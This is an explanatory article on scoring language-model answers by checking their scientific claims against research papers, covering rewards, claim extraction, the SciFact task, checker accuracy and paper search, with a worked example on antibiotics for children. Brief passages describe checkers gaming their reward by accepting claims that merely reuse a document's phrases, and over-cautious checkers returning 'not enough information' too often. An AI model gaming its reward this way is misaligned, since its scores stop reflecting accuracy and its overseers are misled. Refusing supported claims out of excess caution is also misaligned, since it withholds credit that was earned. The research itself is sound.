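# Checking scientific claims in model answers against research literature

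## What it means to check a model's answer against research papers

Literature-based claim checking is a way to evaluate language models' answers to scientific questions. A program splits an answer into separate claims, searches published research for papers relevant to each one, and judges whether those papers support the claim, refute it or leave the question unresolved. Developers can use these judgments to grade a finished model, or to train a model to write answers that do better in the check.

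One system, the answering model, writes the answer. A second system, the checker, finds papers for each claim and gives a verdict on the claim, usually with help from its own language model.

Research papers are a substitute for testing a claim directly. King (2026) points out in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* that mathematicians establish claims by proof, while empirical scientists rely on physical experiments. A computer can check a formal proof or run code on its own. But nobody can rerun a clinical trial every time a model makes a claim about a drug, so the checker has to rely on what earlier experimenters reported.

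### Rewards and reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning trains a model to write answers that earn higher rewards, where a reward is a number that rates an answer. The model writes some answers, a scoring procedure rates them, and the training program adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. Nobody needs to write the ideal answer in advance, but the model learns whatever the scoring procedure happens to favor.

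A common version is group relative policy optimization, or GRPO. Shao and colleagues introduced it in 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek used it to train its reasoning model R1, according to *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025). For each question the model writes a group of answers, and each answer *g* receives a reward *r*. The program then computes the answer's "advantage", given here as in *SVoT* (2026), a paper on spatial reasoning:

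*A*(*g*) = (*r*(*g*) − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose four answers to the same medical question score 0.9, 0.7, 0.7 and 0.5. The mean is 0.7 and the standard deviation is about 0.14, so the advantages are roughly +1.4, 0, 0 and −1.4. Training makes the best answer more likely and the worst less likely. A limit on the size of each update and a penalty for drifting from a reference copy of the model keep the changes gradual.

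If all four answers had scored the same, every advantage would be zero and the model would learn nothing from the question. Subtracting the mean also removes any scoring error that lowers every answer's score by the same amount, but an error that favors one style of answer remains, and training pushes the model toward that style.

### Why approval is a weak guide to technical claims

In mathematics and programming, developers can compute the reward from a known right answer or from tests that the code must pass. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) explains that such rewards are hard to apply to open-ended tasks, which have no answer key. For those tasks, developers have often used people's preferences. Raters compare answers, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict which answer they would prefer, and its predictions serve as the reward. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026)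 gives cost as the reason for using a reward model, which stands in for the raters so that they need to judge far fewer answers.

Human preference ratings work reasonably well when the rater can tell a good answer from a bad one. Someone who asks for a friendlier email knows whether the result is friendlier, but a parent who asks about antibiotics usually cannot tell whether the sentence about bacterial resistance is right, and will judge the answer by its fluency, its length and whether it has references. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists the preference for fluent wrong answers among the common errors in preference data, and includes fact-checking and expert labels among the remedies.

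The best evidence here concerns citations and comes from *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025), which collected about 12,000 votes from members of the public, each of whom had asked a question and compared two anonymous answers from models with web search. For about 800 of the conversations, a language model judged whether each cited page supported the sentence that cited it. Answers with more supporting citations tended to get more votes (a coefficient of 0.285 in the statistical model of the votes), and the association was almost as strong for irrelevant citations (0.273). The analysis is correlational, but the votes were not random, since three experts who looked at 100 of the comparisons agreed with the users 68 percent of the time, against 50 percent by chance. A reward model trained on these votes would therefore have little basis for distinguishing citations that support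 a claim from irrelevant ones.

People may not hold firm preferences about unfamiliar text. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) had participants compare unfamiliar texts and then secretly swapped some of their choices. Participants did not notice 91 percent of the swaps.

*On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 12,249 comparisons of answers to scientific questions, judged by 102 researchers who had access to the cited sources. The researchers tended to prefer answers with fewer citations but more diverse sources. The effects were small, between 2 and 4 percentage points for a typical difference between two answers, and it is unclear whether the researchers opened the papers. Still, the results suggest that experts are less impressed by a long reference list than other raters are. Because experts have little time and a training run needs scores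 for a very large number of answers, there is interest in a program that reads the papers.

### Splitting an answer into claims

A long answer is usually partly right and partly wrong, so the check starts by splitting it into atomic claims. An atomic claim states one finding that can be true or false by itself. *Fact or Fiction* (Wadden, Lin and colleagues, 2020), which introduced an early and influential dataset for this task, adds that a single source should be enough to verify the claim. One of its examples says that airborne droplets of coronavirus can travel at least six feet and can remain in the air for three hours. That example contains two claims, since either half could be false while the other is true.

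A language model usually does the splitting, following written instructions. The prompt in *VeriFact* (2025), a system for checking clinical text, requires each claim to have a subject, a predicate and an object, and to keep the full context in which it appeared. It forbids pronouns, other ambiguous references and added outside knowledge. Under the test in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025), a reader must be able to understand each claim in isolation, and the claim must mean the same in isolation as it did in its context. The second condition is harder to meet, because a claim can be clear on its own even if its meaning has changed.

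An example will make this concrete. Suppose a parent asks whether long-term antibiotics prevent repeat urinary infections in children, and the answering model replies:

> Long-term, low-dose antibiotics may modestly reduce repeat urinary tract infections in children who have already had one, compared with a placebo or no treatment. Children who take them may have a higher risk of infection with bacteria that resist the drug. Nitrofurantoin may lead to fewer resistant infections than trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole. The benefit looks similar in children with and without reflux, a backflow of urine from the bladder toward the kidneys. Preventive antibiotics are a sensible choice for most families.

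The natural source for checking a model's medical answer is a systematic review, which collects and weighs all eligible research on one question by a fixed method. Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes note in *Facts Fade Fast* (2025) that medical researchers place such reviews at the top of their hierarchy of evidence. The best-known producer is the international organization Cochrane. For Cochrane's *Long-term antibiotics for preventing recurrent urinary tract infection in children* (2019), Gabrielle Williams and Jonathan Craig searched trial registers and databases up to July 2018. They included only randomized comparisons and found 16, with 2,036 children. They rated each trial's risk of bias and pooled the results of trials that addressed the same question into one estimate. Only one of the 16 trials had a low risk of bias on every criterion, mostly because the others described their methods poorly.

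The table lists the answer's claims next to the review's results. A risk ratio of 0.75 means treated children had three quarters of the comparison group's risk. The range in brackets is the 95 percent confidence interval. If it includes 1, the result is consistent with the treatment making no difference.

| Name | Claim, with its conditions intact | Result in the 2019 Cochrane review |
|---|---|---|
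| Benefit claim | Long-term antibiotics may modestly reduce repeat urinary infections, compared with placebo or no treatment, in children who have had one | 0.75 (0.28 to 1.98) over all pooled trials; 0.68 (0.48 to 0.95) over trials with concealed allocation |
| Resistance claim | Children on long-term antibiotics may have a higher risk of a urinary infection resistant to the drug than children on placebo or no treatment | 2.40 (0.62 to 9.26) |
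| Drug claim | As preventive treatment in children, nitrofurantoin may lead to fewer resistant urinary infections than trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole | 0.54 (0.31 to 0.92) |
| Reflux claim | Long-term antibiotics reduce repeat urinary infections about equally in children with and without reflux | 0.65 (0.39 to 1.07) with reflux; 0.56 (0.15 to 2.12) without |
| Advice claim | Preventive antibiotics are a sensible choice for most families | No estimate; the reviewers would reserve them for children at high risk |

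Williams and Craig had more confidence in the estimate from trials with concealed allocation, in which the people enrolling a child could not know which treatment the child would get.

Each claim now depends on a few small words that an extractor can easily drop. Without "may", the benefit claim becomes a flat assertion that antibiotics reduce repeat infections, but the pooled data from all the trials are compatible with anything from a large reduction in risk to almost a doubling. The checker may then mark the model down for overstatement, even though its answer was suitably hedged. If the checker instead passes the flat version, the model gets no credit for hedging.

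If a claim about children is shortened to "Long-term antibiotics may reduce repeat urinary infections," it also covers adults, and the checker will look for the wrong trials. Even among children, results differ by group. The regional Italian guideline *Antibiotic Prophylaxis for the Prevention of Urinary Tract Infections in Children* includes a pooled analysis of three observational studies of children with hydroureteronephrosis, a swelling of the kidney and the tube that drains it. About 20 percent of those on preventive antibiotics had a urinary infection, compared with 41 percent of those without. *Antibiotic Stewardship in Pediatric Urinary Tract Infections*, a 2026 review, reports that Chamberlin and colleagues found no significant reduction in children whose only abnormality was a swollen kidney seen before birth.

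The main problem with the drug claim is that it omits the comparison. The trials behind it compared one antibiotic with another, but readers could take "Nitrofurantoin may lead to fewer resistant infections" to mean fewer than with no drug at all. The review's pooled estimate for preventive antibiotics against placebo or no treatment points toward more resistance, although it is very imprecise.

Errors of this kind are common in real systems. *MedScore* (Huang, DeLucia and colleagues, 2025) compared several methods of extracting claims from chatbot answers to medical questions. In one example, a sentence said that if certain tests are rare, a doctor may recommend a specialist. The extractor turned the condition into a separate claim, "The tests are rare", which the sentence never asserted. Two annotators reviewed all the claims extracted from three answers. They accepted as valid 14 of the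 75 claims produced by FActScore, a 2023 method whose prompt was written for biographies, and 28 of the 39 produced by a prompt that Huang and colleagues wrote for medical answers. Three answers are too few to give reliable percentages, but the two methods were also compared on the same 300 answers, checked against the same medical texts. The average share of confirmed claims was 45 percent with FActScore's extraction and 63 percent with the medical prompt. Huang and colleagues also noticed that claims stripped of their conditions sometimes passed too easily, because a very general statement matches many documents.

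A checker can split an answer too finely even when every fragment is accurate. If an answer says that A happened because of B, the checker can confirm both A and B without testing whether B caused A. In *MedSNIP*, Iqbal, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) had annotators regroup the fragments of 276 medical answers into small clusters that keep a finding together with its condition or reason. With the language model GPT-5.4 as checker, the score for detecting false statements (F1, which balances missed errors against false alarms) rose from 0.32 to 0.43. Weaker checkers gained less, and most of their scores fell when a program did the grouping instead of people. An atomic claim should therefore contain one finding and everything that finding depends on.

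### Which claims a paper can settle

The advice claim poses a different problem. Whether the advice is "sensible" depends on how a modest benefit weighs against a possible rise in resistance, and no trial measures that trade-off. A checker could test a related claim, such as that Cochrane's reviewers recommend preventive antibiotics for most children, which is false. But that is a claim about a recommendation, and the extractor would have had to invent it.

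Researchers call a claim check-worthy if it makes sense to test it against evidence, but the boundary is not always clear. Abu Ahmad, Rauscher and colleagues (2026), in *Does Finetuning with Scientific Data Increase Hallucinations?*, took 958 claims from paragraphs that two models wrote on 50 scientific concepts. Two annotators per field, each with at least a bachelor's degree in that field, decided whether each claim was scientifically check-worthy and, if so, whether the evidence they were given supported it.

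They agreed on check-worthiness 77 percent of the time, but Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.29 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Abu Ahmad and colleagues point out that kappa runs low when most items get the same label, so agreement was probably somewhat better than 0.29 suggests. Kappa was highest in the physical sciences and mathematics, at 0.43, and lowest in the arts and humanities, at 0.17. On whether the evidence supported the claim, they agreed 72 percent of the time, with a kappa of 0.30 overall and 0.57 in the life sciences, well above the other fields.

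Both annotators accepted the claim that micropores are less than 2 nanometers in size. They rejected a claim that hospital staff are motivated to strive for excellence, as too vague, and one that Jacques Derrida challenges scholars to reconsider meaning, as opinion. They split over whether silver nanoparticles provide "superior" antibacterial coatings for implants. That claim doesn't say what the coatings are superior to, and the drug claim would have the same problem without its comparison. Another rejected claim reads, in full, "These initiatives analyze decent work." An earlier sentence had presumably named the initiatives, so some of the vagueness probably came from the extraction, not the model's paragraph.

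Keeping or discarding doubtful claims affects the score. The paragraphs in the study were about 200 words long and yielded a median of 19 claims. If 15 of 19 claims are supported and the other four are doubtful, the answer scores 100 percent when the extractor discards those four and 79 percent when the checker counts them as unsupported.

### Four questions that are easy to confuse

"Is this answer right?" can mean at least four things:

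- Is the claim true?
- Does the literature support it?
- Does the cited paper support it?
- Does the answer help the reader?

Whether a claim about antibiotics in children is true depends on what happens in children who take them, even if no one has run a trial. The claim's support in the literature can change while its truth stays the same, because support depends on what researchers have studied and how well. Vladika and colleagues' dataset labels the antibiotics question "not enough information" for the 2011 version of the Cochrane review and "supported" for the 2019 version, though the drugs presumably worked the same way throughout.

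Checking a claim against one paper is also different from checking it against the literature as a whole. Wadden and colleagues didn't give their claims an overall truth label, because doing that accurately would take a systematic review by a team of experts. Instead, they label each pair of a claim and one paper's abstract as supports, refutes or no information. For the benefit claim, the verdict depends on which paper the checker finds, even if it represents that paper faithfully. A checker that finds the 2019 Cochrane review will probably return "support". One that finds *Management of Pediatric Urinary Tract Infections*, a 2022 expert consensus, will read that long-term preventive antibiotics seem to have no effect on recurrence, and may well return "refute".

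If the answer gives references, one can check whether each cited paper supports the sentence that cites it. A true and well-supported claim can fail this test because the model attached the wrong reference. Many automatic citation checks are much less strict. Abu Ahmad and colleagues built one that tests only whether the cited publication exists. When they checked 115 citations from two open models by hand, 35 pointed to a real publication and 25 of those were on the right topic, though this does not show that any of the 25 supported the text.

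An answer can pass every check above and still not help the reader. For example, one that gave only the benefit claim would pass but leave the parent unaware of resistance. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that methods that verify extracted claims cannot detect such an omission, because these methods check only what the answer contains. A claim can also be right in general but wrong for the person asking. Iqbal and colleagues had annotators judge each statement in both ways, and the two labels differed for 124 of 2,524 statements (4.9 percent), mostly in answers about a particular patient. The parent's child might have a normal urinary tract and have had one infection with fever. Even if the literature supports the benefit claim, preventive antibiotics are not indicated for that child, according to *Antibiotic Stewardship in Pediatric Urinary Tract Infections*.

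### The case for a literature-based reward

A literature-based reward is a training score computed from the verdicts on an answer's claims. Its appeal is that it would replace "people liked this answer" with something closer to "the evidence bears this answer out", in fields where no answer key exists. The argument for it needs four premises:

1. A program can extract the claims in an answer faithfully, so that each keeps the meaning it had there.
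2. The checker reports correctly what the papers say about each claim.
3. What the papers say tracks the truth, so that claims with support in the literature are much likelier to be true than claims without it.
4. All this survives training against the reward, when the answering model's way of writing shifts toward whatever scores well.

If all four hold, a model that learns to earn a higher reward will also learn to make more accurate claims. They don't guarantee that its answers will be more useful. Showing that would require a further argument about relevance and omission.

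The score reflects the accuracy of an answer only if the program extracts the claims the answer makes, judges them correctly against the papers, and uses papers that are reliable. If any of these conditions fails, training can still raise the score, but the increase no longer means that the answers have become more accurate. Researchers can check all three conditions on a fixed collection of answers and studies. Testing whether the score remains valid during training requires a different method, because it depends on answers the model has not yet learned to write.

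## How a paper is judged to support or refute a claim

Many tests of claim checkers derive from SciFact, the dataset that Wadden and colleagues published in 2020. It fixed the inputs and outputs for comparing claims with papers, so researchers could score a checker against human-written labels. The scores from 2020 to 2022 are outdated, but researchers still use the claims and labels, and some of their limits carry over to newer tests.

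### The SciFact task

The checker receives a claim and a collection of abstracts. The correct verdict for each abstract is support, refute or not enough information (NEI). The checker has to find the abstracts that support or refute the claim (its evidence abstracts), give a verdict for each, and pick out the sentences that justify the verdict.

A rationale is a minimal set of sentences from which an expert, reading them in the context of the abstract, could reasonably conclude that the paper supports or refutes the claim. One abstract can contain several rationales. For a claim that antibiotics weaken the gut's resistance to the bacterium *Clostridium difficile*, annotators marked two sentences in the same abstract, either of which was enough. About 94 percent of the rationales in SciFact are a single sentence.

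SciFact labels each pair of claim and abstract separately, so two abstracts can receive opposite verdicts on the same claim. This never happens in the main dataset, where 1,278 of the 1,409 claims have only one cited abstract. It did happen when Wadden and colleagues ran their own checker on 36 claims about COVID-19. One claim was that coronavirus patients had responded well to the drug combination lopinavir/ritonavir. The checker found one abstract reporting lower viral loads after treatment and another reporting that the drugs had failed.

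### Where the claims and abstracts came from

SciFact's claims come from citation sentences, in which scientists summarize findings from the papers they cite. Wadden and colleagues collected sentences citing articles that had at least ten citations and came mainly from well-regarded journals such as *Nature*, *Cell* and *BMJ*. A group of 23 annotators, mostly life-science students, rewrote the sentences as atomic claims. One annotator was given a sentence about the need for research on a signaling pathway in fat tissue, with a passing mention that another signal, IL-6, matters in heart disease. The annotator kept only the second part, writing, "IL-6 signaling plays a major role in atherosclerotic cardiovascular disease." The annotators didn't see the cited abstract while writing, so they couldn't copy its wording.

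Researchers mostly cite papers that agree with them, so this method yields hardly any refuted claims. To get some, an expert in language processing wrote negated versions of existing claims, usually by reversing the direction of an effect. For example, in a claim about a high count of small red blood cells, the expert changed "protects against severe anemia" to "raises vulnerability to severe anemia". The expert skipped any claim that could be negated only with an obvious word such as "not". The dataset has 556 supported claims, 337 refuted claims and 516 labeled NEI.

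The checker searches a collection of 5,183 abstracts. It includes the cited papers and, as distractors, papers cited in a different paragraph of the same article. Distractors tend to be on similar topics, which makes the search harder. A collection of millions of papers would be more realistic, but it would contain evidence that no annotator had seen, and a checker would lose points for finding it.

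Annotators read abstracts instead of whole papers because abstracts are quicker to label and earlier attempts with full documents had produced poor agreement. They found evidence in 63 percent of the cited abstracts. For many of the remaining claims, the evidence is probably in the body of the paper.

To test SciFact's labels, a second annotator independently judged 232 pairs of claim and abstract. Agreement was good, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.75. Abu Ahmad and colleagues found a kappa of 0.30 for claims taken from models' paragraphs, probably partly because a model's sentences can be vague, while SciFact's annotators wrote their claims to be checkable.

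As another control, Wadden and colleagues tested whether negated claims could be identified by their wording. They trained a model to predict the label from the claim alone, without the abstract, and it was right 44.5 percent of the time. Always answering "support" would have been right for about 41 percent of the claims in that part of the dataset, so the wording provides very little information about the label. The same kind of model reached 75.7 percent when it also received the evidence sentences.

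### A worked example of the scoring

SciFact's scores are built from precision and recall. Precision is the share of the checker's support and refute verdicts that are correct. Recall is the share of all evidence abstracts that the checker both found and labeled correctly. F1 combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose a checker works on four of the claims about preventive antibiotics in children. The abstracts and labels here are invented.

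| Claim | Abstract | Annotators' label | Checker's verdict | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit claim | A | Support | Support | Correct |
| Benefit claim | B | Support | NEI | Missed |
| Benefit claim | C | Support | Never found the abstract | Missed |
| Resistance claim | D | Refute | Support | Wrong |
| Drug claim | E | Support | Support | Correct |
| Drug claim | F | NEI | Support | False alarm |
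| Reflux claim | G | NEI | NEI | Not counted |

The checker gave four support or refute verdicts (A, D, E and F), and two were correct, so precision is 2/4 = 0.50. It got two of the five evidence abstracts (A to E) right, so recall is 2/5 = 0.40. F1 is 2 × 0.50 × 0.40 / 0.90, or about 0.44.

The mistake on abstract D lowers both precision and recall. The correct NEI label on abstract G raises neither score, but a false alarm there would have lowered precision.

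A stricter version of the score also requires the checker to choose at most three sentences that together contain a complete rationale. If the checker had picked the wrong sentence from abstract E, only abstract A would count, and precision would fall to 0.25, recall to 0.20 and F1 to 0.22.

### The first checker and its successors

The checker that Wadden and colleagues built, called VeriSci, works in three stages:

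1. It retrieves the three abstracts whose words best match the claim, with rare words counting for more.
2. A language model reads each sentence of an abstract next to the claim and keeps the ones that look like evidence.
3. A second language model reads the claim and the kept sentences, and gives the verdict. If the second stage kept nothing, the verdict is NEI.

The table gives its F1 scores, in percent, on 300 test claims.

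| What the score requires | Checker searches for abstracts | Evidence abstracts supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Correct verdict | 47.4 | 74.7 |
| Correct verdict and rationale | 46.5 | 72.7 |
| Correct verdict, with the right sentences supplied | 67.2 | 83.3 |

VeriSci scored about 27 points lower when it had to search for the abstracts itself. Requiring a rationale lowered its score by only one or two points, so when it gave the right verdict, it had nearly always found the right sentences. The right-hand column is also an easier test because every abstract supplied there either supports or refutes the claim. VeriSci therefore can't make the mistake of giving a verdict on an abstract that does neither.

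*Scientific Claim Verification with VERT5ERINI* (Pradeep, Ma and colleagues, 2020) raised the F1 score with search from 47.4 to 64.9 by using a larger language model, T5, with about 3 billion parameters, at all three stages. A year later, *MultiVerS* (Wadden, Lo and colleagues, 2021) reached 72.5, partly by processing the whole abstract before giving a verdict.

### What the checker has to work out

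An abstract rarely repeats a claim word for word. Wadden and colleagues examined cases where VeriSci failed despite having the right abstract, and classified the abilities it lacked.

Judging whether a paper supports a claim can require background knowledge. For example, one abstract reports that feeding rapamycin to adult *Drosophila* extends their lives. This supports the claim that rapamycin slows aging in fruit flies, but only a reader who knows that *Drosophila* is a fruit fly can tell.

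Whether a sentence supports or refutes a claim can depend on the direction of the effect it reports. Troponin is a protein found in heart muscle, and a raised level in the blood is a sign of heart injury. In one example, a sentence about higher troponin supports a claim about heart injury. Changing only "higher" to "lower" would make the sentence refute the claim.

Whether a hazard ratio supports a claim depends on the event it measures. One claim is that weight-loss surgery improves the resolution of diabetes. The abstract gives a hazard ratio of 9.29, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 6.84 to 12.62. A hazard ratio compares how quickly an event happens in two groups. Here the event is recovery from diabetes, so a value well above 1 supports the claim. The same value would count strongly against surgery if the event were death.

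Judging whether a paper supports a claim can require reasoning about cause and effect. For example, one claim is that a protein called MVP makes tumors less aggressive. In the experiment described in the abstract, researchers removed MVP and tumor growth slowed. This implies that the protein was helping the tumors grow, so the abstract refutes the claim.

Sometimes the evidence sentence depends on another part of the abstract. For example, a sentence reporting that children in "the intervention group" developed at least as well as the others refutes a claim that diets low in saturated fat harm infants' development. But the reader needs a different sentence to learn that the intervention was such a diet.

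For *MultiVerS*, Wadden and colleagues had an annotator examine 128 examples from SciFact. In 46 of them, the rationale (the sentences marked as evidence) was sufficient only when read with the rest of the abstract. The system that read the whole abstract scored 84.5 on examples with self-contained rationales and 72.7 on those that needed context. A version that judged claims from the selected sentences alone scored 90.7 and 70.0. Its larger drop suggests that it had learned to give verdicts on too little evidence.

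### Refuted, unsupported or unknown

A paper that fails to support a claim doesn't necessarily refute it. The checking instructions in *LLMpedia* (2026), a project that has language models write encyclopedia articles, allow a verdict of "refuted" only if the evidence contains a statement incompatible with the claim, as when the claim dates a founding to 1850 and the evidence dates it to 1920. If the evidence doesn't mention the matter, the verdict is "insufficient". Without this rule, according to *LLMpedia*, a checker counts missing information as contradiction and labels too many claims false. A model trained on those verdicts would be penalized as much for stating an obscure fact as for making an error.

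Some other projects count a claim as refuted when they find no evidence either way. Pradeep and colleagues also tested their checker on a set of COVID-19 claims whose creators had labeled unverifiable claims as refuted. To match those labels, they had the checker return "refute" whenever it found no evidence. It therefore "refuted" the claim that Bill Gates caused COVID-19 infections without finding any paper that contradicted it. This rule is reasonable for a rumor that no biomedical researcher would bother to study, but it would also refute a true claim about a rare disease if the search missed the right paper.

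Some abstracts report a lack of evidence. *MultiVerS* includes an example from another dataset with the claim that ibuprofen worsens COVID-19 symptoms. The abstract reports that no evidence so far supports discouraging ibuprofen use, and the label is "refutes". Under the rule in *LLMpedia*, "insufficient" would be at least as defensible, because a lack of evidence for harm early in a pandemic may only mean that nobody had done the studies.

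The label NEI is ambiguous too. In SciFact it means that the abstract, or the collection, has no evidence on the claim. SciFact gives this label to the claim that arterioles, the smallest arteries, have a wider channel than venules, the smallest veins, even though an anatomy textbook would settle the question.

In the HealthFC dataset, the label NEI (not enough information) describes the state of medical knowledge. Vladika, Schneider and Matthes (2023) built the dataset from 750 health questions that a team at Cochrane Austria had investigated for the public. For 423 of them, the team found that relevant studies were missing or too weak for a verdict. One question was whether the herbal remedy cat's claw relieves joint disease. The studies had few patients and tested very different preparations, so they could not settle the question. A model trained on the dataset selected a sentence about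 promising laboratory and animal results and wrongly answered "supported".

A "not enough information" (NEI) label can mean that the collection has no evidence on a claim, or that experts have searched and the question is still open. In the first case, the checker should search elsewhere before it holds anything against the answer. In the second, an answer that flatly states that cat's claw works is overconfident, and an answer that says nobody knows is correct. *Comparing Knowledge Sources for Open-Domain Scientific Claim Verification* (Vladika and Matthes, 2024) left out all NEI claims when comparing results across four datasets, because the datasets that had the label defined it differently.

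More recent work has added other labels. In *What Makes Medical Claims (Un)Verifiable?* (2024), annotators searched the biomedical database PubMed themselves and stopped if they had found no evidence after three minutes. *MedFact* (2025), a Chinese dataset for checking models' medical answers, separates irrelevant evidence from evidence that is relevant but unclear. *Does Recursive Knowledge Construction Help Agents Verify Consensus Claims in Science?* (2026) has a label for conflicting literature, but under its instructions, a model working from memory must also mark a claim as refuted if no known experiment substantiates it.

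| Source | Label | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| SciFact | NEI | The abstract contains no evidence on the claim |
| HealthFC | NEI | Experts searched and found the studies missing or too weak |
| *What Makes Medical Claims (Un)Verifiable?* | Unverifiable | An annotator found nothing on PubMed in three minutes |
| *MedFact* | Uncertain | The evidence is insufficient or unclear |
| *MedFact* | Not applicable | The evidence is irrelevant |
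| *Does Recursive Knowledge Construction Help Agents Verify Consensus Claims in Science?* | Uncertain | The literature is ambiguous, incomplete or conflicting, or the model knows too little |

A reward that treats all six the same would penalize a model for a bad search, an irrelevant paper and a real gap in knowledge, though only the gap in knowledge is relevant to how the model should have answered.

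### How well checkers judge papers in 2026

In *MultiVerS*, Wadden and colleagues suggested that deciding whether an abstract supports or refutes an atomic claim might be nearly solved when the abstract is known to contain evidence and about 1,000 labeled examples from the same field are available. Their system scored 80.9 on this part of the task, and a second human annotator scored 89.1.

Today's general-purpose models need no such examples, but they still have trouble recognizing when the evidence is insufficient. In *DEEPSCIVERIFY*, Sadeghi, Khajavi and colleagues (2026) tested four models on SCitance, a dataset derived from SciFact that uses the original citation sentences as claims. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right 93.2 percent of the time when every abstract either supported or contradicted the claim, but only 81.1 percent when "not enough information" (NEI) was also a possible answer.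 Accuracy for the other three models fell by between 9 and 14 percentage points.

The models also made opposite errors. On a larger part of the dataset, GPT-5.4 returned NEI for 33 percent of the claims that the abstract supported, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 returned "support" for 34 percent of the claims whose correct label was NEI. If these models were used to assign reward, GPT-5.4 would deny it to many supported claims and Claude Sonnet 4.6 would give it to many unsupported ones.

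Sadeghi and colleagues first use the cautious model, GPT-5.4, to check the claim against the abstract. If it gives a definite verdict, the check ends there. If it returns NEI, the system looks for the full paper and picks the two passages most similar to the claim. An older model, GPT-4, then judges those passages together with the abstract. The first step settled 67 percent of the cases. Overall accuracy was 86.7 percent, compared with 82.2 percent for the best model that read only abstracts.

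Checking the full text when the abstract leaves doubt makes sense, because SciFact's annotators often found no evidence in an abstract. But the test set had only 91 claims, so the improvement amounts to about four claims. The labels also describe only the abstracts. If the evidence is only in the body of the paper, the official answer is still NEI, and a checker that finds the evidence is marked wrong. Some of the improvement may therefore come from running the claims GPT-5.4 left undecided through a second, less cautious model. The system also obtained the full text of only 81 percent of the papers, compared with 95 percent of the abstracts.

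Requiring two checkers to agree on a verdict can make the results worse. Lakshmi Narayanan, Narenkarthik and Naren Kumar (2026) tested this in *An Experimental Study of Hybrid Retrieval, NLI and Open-source LLMs*, with 2,035 claims from SciFact and a clinical dataset. The language model Qwen3 8B alone scored 0.79 (the average of its F1 scores for the three labels). The score fell to 0.74 when a second model, which judged one sentence at a time, had to agree with every support or refute verdict. The second model scored only 0.32 alone, largely because it could return NEI (not enough information) only if the evidence for and against the claim was almost evenly balanced, between 48 and 52 percent, even though NEI was the right answer for half the claims. Because the second model was so weak, we can't conclude much from this experiment about requiring agreement from a better one.

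Very small checkers would reduce the computation needed for a reward. *ThinknCheck* (Rao, Han and Callison-Burch, 2026) trains a model with 1 billion parameters to write a short explanation before its verdict. The training data are about 24,000 examples with explanations by a larger model, GPT-4o-mini, and include only cases where GPT-4o-mini reached the correct label. The checker's verdict is either "supported" or "not supported", so it doesn't distinguish a refuted claim from one that the paper doesn't address.

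ThinknCheck achieved a balanced accuracy of 78.1 percent on a large general benchmark. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of supported claims that a checker accepts and the share of unsupported claims that it rejects. A checker that always gives the same answer scores 50 percent. MiniCheck, a specialized checker with 7 billion parameters, scored 77.4 percent, and a version of ThinknCheck trained without explanations scored 57.5 percent.

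ThinknCheck scored 64.7 on SciFact, which wasn't part of its training data. MiniCheck scored 50.0, but 64.7 is still a weak result for a possible source of rewards. ThinknCheck's most common error was excessive caution, which accounted for 41 percent of its mistakes. The version without explanations scored 21.7, which Rao and colleagues take as evidence that reasoning helps the checker handle unfamiliar material. But reversing all of that version's verdicts would have given 78.3, better than any checker in the comparison. A score so far below chance suggests a fault in the output or the evaluation, so the SciFact comparison is poor evidence that reasoning helps.

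Rao and colleagues also tried to improve the checker with reinforcement learning, rewarding correct verdicts in the right format, but its balanced accuracy on the general benchmark fell from 78.1 to 74.2. The checker had become more likely to accept claims just because they reused the document's phrases.

Stronger models can also take shortcuts that tests like SciFact may not reveal. Most of SciFact's refuted claims reverse the main effect, so a checker can catch them by testing only the most prominent part of the claim. Liu, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *When Verification Fails*, looked for this shortcut on three other scientific benchmarks, whose false claims also contain one prominent error. They wrote new false claims in which the prominent part was correct but the error lay in how several facts fit together. For example, a claim might give the right infection rates for two groups of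 children but compare them incorrectly.

Liu and colleagues tested eight commercial models, and all of them did worse on the new claims. GPT-5.4 rejected 94 percent of the ordinary false claims about clinical trials and 89 percent of the new ones. Gemini 3.0 Flash, reading charts from papers, fell from 87 to 61 percent. Supplying the relevant facts one by one didn't consistently help, which suggests that the models could find the facts but had trouble combining them. When Gemini 3.0 Flash was told to accept a claim only if the evidence supported every part of it, it rejected more of the false claims but also more of the true ones. Having it list the parts of each claim first did not remove that trade-off.

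## Finding the papers that bear on a claim

Most of the recent tests described so far gave the checker the right paper. A checker that scores a model's answers has to find the paper first, often in PubMed, the US government's index of biomedical research. *Overview of TREC 2025 Biomedical Generative Retrieval (BioGen) Track* (Gupta, Demner-Fushman and colleagues, 2026) describes a search competition that used a copy of PubMed with 26.8 million abstracts.

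If the search misses the evidence, even a checker that reads perfectly should return "not enough information" (NEI). A weaker checker may give a confident verdict based on a loosely related paper.

### How the search works

Take the drug claim from the example answer: as preventive treatment in children, nitrofurantoin may lead to fewer resistant urinary infections than trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole.

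Keyword search ranks papers by the words they share with the query. The usual formula, BM25, gives rare words more weight, so "nitrofurantoin" counts for far more than "children". If the query is the claim itself, a paper that calls the second drug by its other name, co-trimoxazole, would lose most of the score for mentioning it. PubMed's own search by default returns only papers that match every term, so a long query can easily return nothing.

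Embedding search, also called dense retrieval, uses a model to turn each text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The program then ranks abstracts by how close their numbers are to the query's. This method can match the claim to a paper on co-trimoxazole. But it may also rank papers on treating infections with nitrofurantoin above papers on preventing them, because the topics are close.

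Many systems run both searches and merge the results. In a common method, reciprocal rank fusion, a paper gets 1/(60 + rank) points from each list. A paper that comes 2nd in one list and 10th in the other scores 1/62 + 1/70, or about 0.030. It ranks above a paper that comes 1st in one list and 500th in the other, which scores about 0.018.

Re-ranking adds a slower model that processes the query together with each candidate paper and reorders the list. It could distinguish a paper that compares the two drugs for prevention from one that compares them for treatment. Processing millions of abstracts this way would take too long, so re-ranking is applied only to the papers the first search found and can't recover any it missed.

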